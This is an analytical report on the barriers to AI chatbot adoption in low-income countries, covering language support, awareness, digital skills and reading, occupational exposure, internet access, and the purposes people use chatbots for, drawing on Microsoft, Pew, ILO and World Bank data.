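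Language may matter more for people who come online later. Zambia, Pakistan and Papua New Guinea are all classed as low-resource language countries, yet they have the highest shares of internet users who use AI among the 15 least connected economies in Microsoft's data. This may be because many of the minority who are online can use a chatbot in English. As less educated people get online, a larger share of internet users will need a chatbot that works in their own language.

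### Who can use a chatbot in English

Conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 fit the view that people use AI less when it works poorly in their language. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* compared how often people used each language with how well AI models scored in it on a benchmark of academic questions. The 15 models averaged 65% accuracy in languages of Europe and the Americas, 58% in those of Asia and Oceania, and 41% in the five African languages tested. People rarely used a language in which models scored below about 65%. Even Arabic appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, and African languages were almost absent.

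The overrepresentation of English among Copilot users in Africa and Asia implies a large difference between people who speak it and people who don't. Suppose 20% of a country's population speak English, but 60% of its chatbot users write in English. English speakers must then make up at least 60% of users, so their rate of use is at least six times that of everyone else:

(60% / 20%) / (40% / 80%) = 6

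Language may not cause all of that difference, because English speakers in such a country are also likely to be richer, better educated and more often online. The data include only people who used Copilot, so they cannot show how many others gave up because it handled their language badly.

### Did better Japanese bring more users?

Microsoft's most detailed evidence that better language support raises AI use comes from Japan. On a general knowledge test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50% in Japanese and 70% in English in 2023. GPT-4o scored 80% in Japanese and 89% in English in August 2024. On a harder version of the test a year later, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese (87%) than in English (85%). Microsoft links these improvements to a 34% rise in AI use in Japan between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

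The timing fits only loosely. More than half of the gap between the two languages had closed by August 2024, but only about 17% of working-age Japanese used AI in the first half of 2025. People may take a year or more to notice that a chatbot has improved, but with a lag that long, almost any growth could be attributed to an earlier model.

English-speaking countries are a useful comparison because their users did not benefit from AI models' improved Japanese. In the first quarter of 2026, AI use rose by 3.4 percentage points in Japan, 3.3 in the United Kingdom, 3.0 in the United States and 3.8 in Ireland. Because Japan started from a lower level, its odds of AI use rose faster, by about 23%, compared with about 15% in the United States and the United Kingdom. The models' better Japanese could explain the difference, but so could the new national policies and wider choice of AI products that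 Microsoft also mentions.

Japan's experience is also a poor guide for languages such as Hausa or Chichewa. Misra, Zamir and colleagues class Japanese as a high-resource language and Korean, Microsoft's other main example, as mid-resource. Developers had plenty of text to improve their models in both languages.

Growth elsewhere in Asia is more encouraging. Five of the 15 economies where AI use has grown fastest since June 2025 count as low-resource (Mongolia, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Cambodia). But the language study found no clear change between 2024 and 2025 in the gap between low-resource countries and the rest. The estimated change was 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00.

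A better test of how language affects AI use would use the release of a model that performs much better than its predecessors in some languages but not others, as *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* proposes. If AI use grew by five points among speakers of the languages with better performance and by three among similar speakers of other languages, the improvement would account for about two points of the growth.

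### Awareness of AI

Demand for AI chatbots depends on people having heard of them. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% had heard a little and 14% had heard nothing. In the United States, 47% had heard a lot, compared with 12% in Kenya. The share in India was 14%, according to BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds*. India and Kenya were the only countries where fewer than half of adults had heard at least a little.

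Pew's national figures include people who are offline, so they only roughly indicate awareness among internet users. Only about 36% of Kenyans were online, so if 40% of adults there had heard of AI, for example, that could include everyone online. The figures are more informative for India, where about 62% of the population use the internet. If fewer than half of adults there have heard of AI, at least a fifth of internet users probably have not, or did not answer the question.

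Even that may overstate the barrier, because a person can use a chatbot without knowing the term "artificial intelligence". Someone who asks Meta AI a question in WhatsApp might still tell an interviewer they have heard nothing about AI.

Awareness also rises with internet use. In Poland, 68% of adults who are online almost constantly have heard a lot about AI, compared with 26% of those who go online less often. Some people may have heard about AI because they use it, so a link between awareness and use would not show which came first.

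Awareness is also not enough to make people use AI. Japan had the highest share of adults who had heard a lot about AI, at 53%, but Microsoft's connected AI share there was 19%, compared with 28% in the United States. In Kenya or India, telling people about free chatbots might still raise use cheaply. Researchers could test this by showing a free chatbot to a randomly chosen half of the internet users in a household survey and asking both halves about their AI use a few months later.

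### Digital skills and reading

The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* treats basic digital skills as necessary for adopting AI tools. That is plausible, but the regional figures do not make skills look like the main reason for low use among people online. Microsoft finds a wide gap in these skills between the Global North and South, but much of it exists because fewer people in the South are online at all. Dividing the skills figures by internet use, and treating both as shares of the population, gives:

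| | Global North | Global South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users with basic digital skills | 78% | 73% | 1.06 |
| AI users as a share of people with these skills | 39% | 32% | 1.23 |
| AI users as a share of internet users | 31% | 23% | 1.30 |

The third ratio is the product of the first two. On a log scale, skills account for only about a fifth of the gap in AI use among people online. The other four-fifths remain when comparing only people who have the skills.

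This calculation depends on patchy skills data, and the averages for the South mostly reflect large middle-income countries. It also leaves out skills that matter more for chatbots, such as asking a clear question and spotting a wrong answer. In the poorest countries, reading may be the bigger obstacle. According to the World Bank, nearly nine in ten 10-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read a simple text. Adults who are already online read much better than these children, but the figure suggests that many future internet users will struggle with a text chatbot. The Bank recommends offering AI through voice calls on basic phones for people who cannot read.

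### Worry about AI

Distrust does not explain why use is lower in poorer countries. In a Pew survey reported by IT-Online, concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where about half of adults are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Yet Australia has one of the highest rates of AI use, at 39.5% of working-age people in early 2026. In India, 89% of adults trust their country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in the survey.

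Within a country, people who distrust AI may still use it less than others do, but Pew's country averages cannot show this. GSMA found that safety worries commonly keep people from using the internet more. These worries may also put some people off chatbots, but this is a guess, and confirming it would require asking them.

### Jobs with little for a chatbot to do

A chatbot helps most with tasks that involve text, such as writing emails, summarizing documents or planning lessons. Farming and construction involve fewer of these tasks. An informal business may deal with its customers face to face and keep few written records, so it has little for a chatbot to draft or summarize.

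*Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a paper from the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), estimates how many jobs generative AI could affect in 135 countries. It uses an index that scores nearly 30,000 work tasks by how far AI could automate them. AI might replace workers in occupations where most tasks score high, but where the scores are mixed, it is more likely to help with some tasks while the worker does the rest.

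About 32% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to AI in one of these ways, compared with about 15% in low-income countries. Farming, which employs a large share of workers in poor countries, has hardly any exposure anywhere. But the gap almost disappears among people with a college education:

| Share of jobs exposed to generative AI | High-income countries | Low-income countries | Ratio |
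|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 32% | 15% | 2.1 |
| College-educated workers | 37.7% | 32.5% | 1.2 |

Internet users in low-income countries are better educated than the rest of the population, so the ratio for them should be between 1.2 and 2.1. People online in high-income countries are probably three to ten times as likely to use AI as those in low-income countries. Differences in occupation could therefore explain part of that gap, but not most of it, unless each exposed job leads to much more AI use in a high-income country than in a low-income one.

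Gmyrek and colleagues compared skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in poorer countries do less analysis and problem-solving, even in the same occupations. The index takes its tasks from Polish job descriptions, so it probably overstates how much AI could help an office manager in a poor country.

However, some of this apparent lack of suitable work may be a lack of equipment, which is a barrier to access. For the 15 low- and middle-income countries in one of the surveys, the researchers predicted workers' analytical tasks from how much they used a computer at work. They did not use workers' own answers about these tasks, partly because many were missing. An accountant whose office has no computer would therefore appear to do less analysis.

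### Jobs that could gain but lack a connection

The ILO paper also estimates that AI could help workers in 441.8 million jobs across 49 countries, which together have 43% of the world's employment. In 66.9 million of these jobs, or 15%, the worker is not online. The other 375 million workers are online, so for most of the workers AI could help, something other than internet access determines whether they use it.

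The gaps are much larger than average in the poorest countries. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to AI, but only a tenth of the people in those jobs, or 1.2% of all workers, have internet access. Shop assistants make up 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all of those in Poland are online, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau. The true worldwide figure is probably well above 15%, because the sample lacks good data for many low-income countries.

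An earlier estimate for Latin America looks far worse, but it measures something different. The World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean* estimates that digital gaps hold back up to half of the jobs that AI could make more productive, or about 17 million. The ILO paper counts workers without internet access, mostly at home, while Gmyrek and Winkler counted jobs affected by a "lack of use of digital technologies". Their count includes workers whose employer has no computers, who clearly face an access barrier, but also workers who could use one and have no reason to, who may not.

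### Farmers may need AI in another form

A list of work tasks may not show how useful AI is to someone who makes risky decisions. In the Indian state of Telangana, an AI weather forecasting system helped small farmers prepare for the season. According to the World Bank, some raised their farm spending by as much as a third, while others saved as much as $560 each. The system was not a chatbot, and the farmers did not have to work out what to ask. Farming scores near zero on the ILO's index, but these farmers evidently valued the information.

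Low chatbot use among farmers is weak evidence that they have no use for AI, because it may only show that a general-purpose chatbot is the wrong product for them. AI tools for skilled work can also be poorly suited to their users. In Nigeria, a medical AI tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. A clinic that stopped using it would appear to have little demand for AI, but might welcome a version trained on Nigerian data.

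### Schoolwork and other uses

How people already use chatbots gives some idea of who is likely to find them useful. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* sampled up to 250 regular Copilot users in each of 227 countries and territories between April and September 2024, nearly 55,000 people in all. Many of these places had at least 50 regular users, so a lack of any available chatbot is unlikely to explain much of the low use.

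The researchers used an AI model to sort nearly 690,000 conversations into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care and leisure. Schooling was the main use for most users in two-thirds of the countries. Its share tended to be lower in countries with higher GDP per person, with a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean that it always falls as income rises. Leisure's share tended to be higher in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.69.

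If people in poor countries see chatbots mainly as a study aid, adults who have left school may see no reason to try one. People who use chatbots for schoolwork also tend to use them mainly for that. Among people who had ever used Copilot for schoolwork, 58% used it mostly for schoolwork, while 31% of those who had ever used it for leisure used it mostly for leisure.

But the pattern may reflect who starts first more than what people need. Students may be the earliest users everywhere, and poorer countries were at an earlier stage of adoption in 2024. People with paid jobs in rich countries may also have been using ChatGPT or a paid service instead of Copilot, which would raise the share of leisure use among the remaining Copilot users.

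Newer data from four countries show a wider range of uses. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) covers 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people who were paid to share their full ChatGPT histories. Personal matters accounted for 55–64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. People in India and Brazil often asked about health, and those in Nigeria and Pakistan about religion. Pakistanis also used ChatGPT to translate between Urdu and English, so a language barrier can be a reason to use a chatbot.

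None of these personal uses requires an office job or a university place, which suggests that demand could spread well beyond students and professionals. But the researchers recruited participants through Clickworker, a website that pays for small online tasks, and the median age in Pakistan was 24. Such people are more at ease with technology than most internet users in their countries.

Both studies also leave out the people whose reasons matter most here. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited only active ChatGPT users, and the Copilot study excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations. Some of those excluded had tried a chatbot and decided not to come back. Researchers could ask such people why they stopped, and other internet users why they never started, by adding only a few questions to a household survey.
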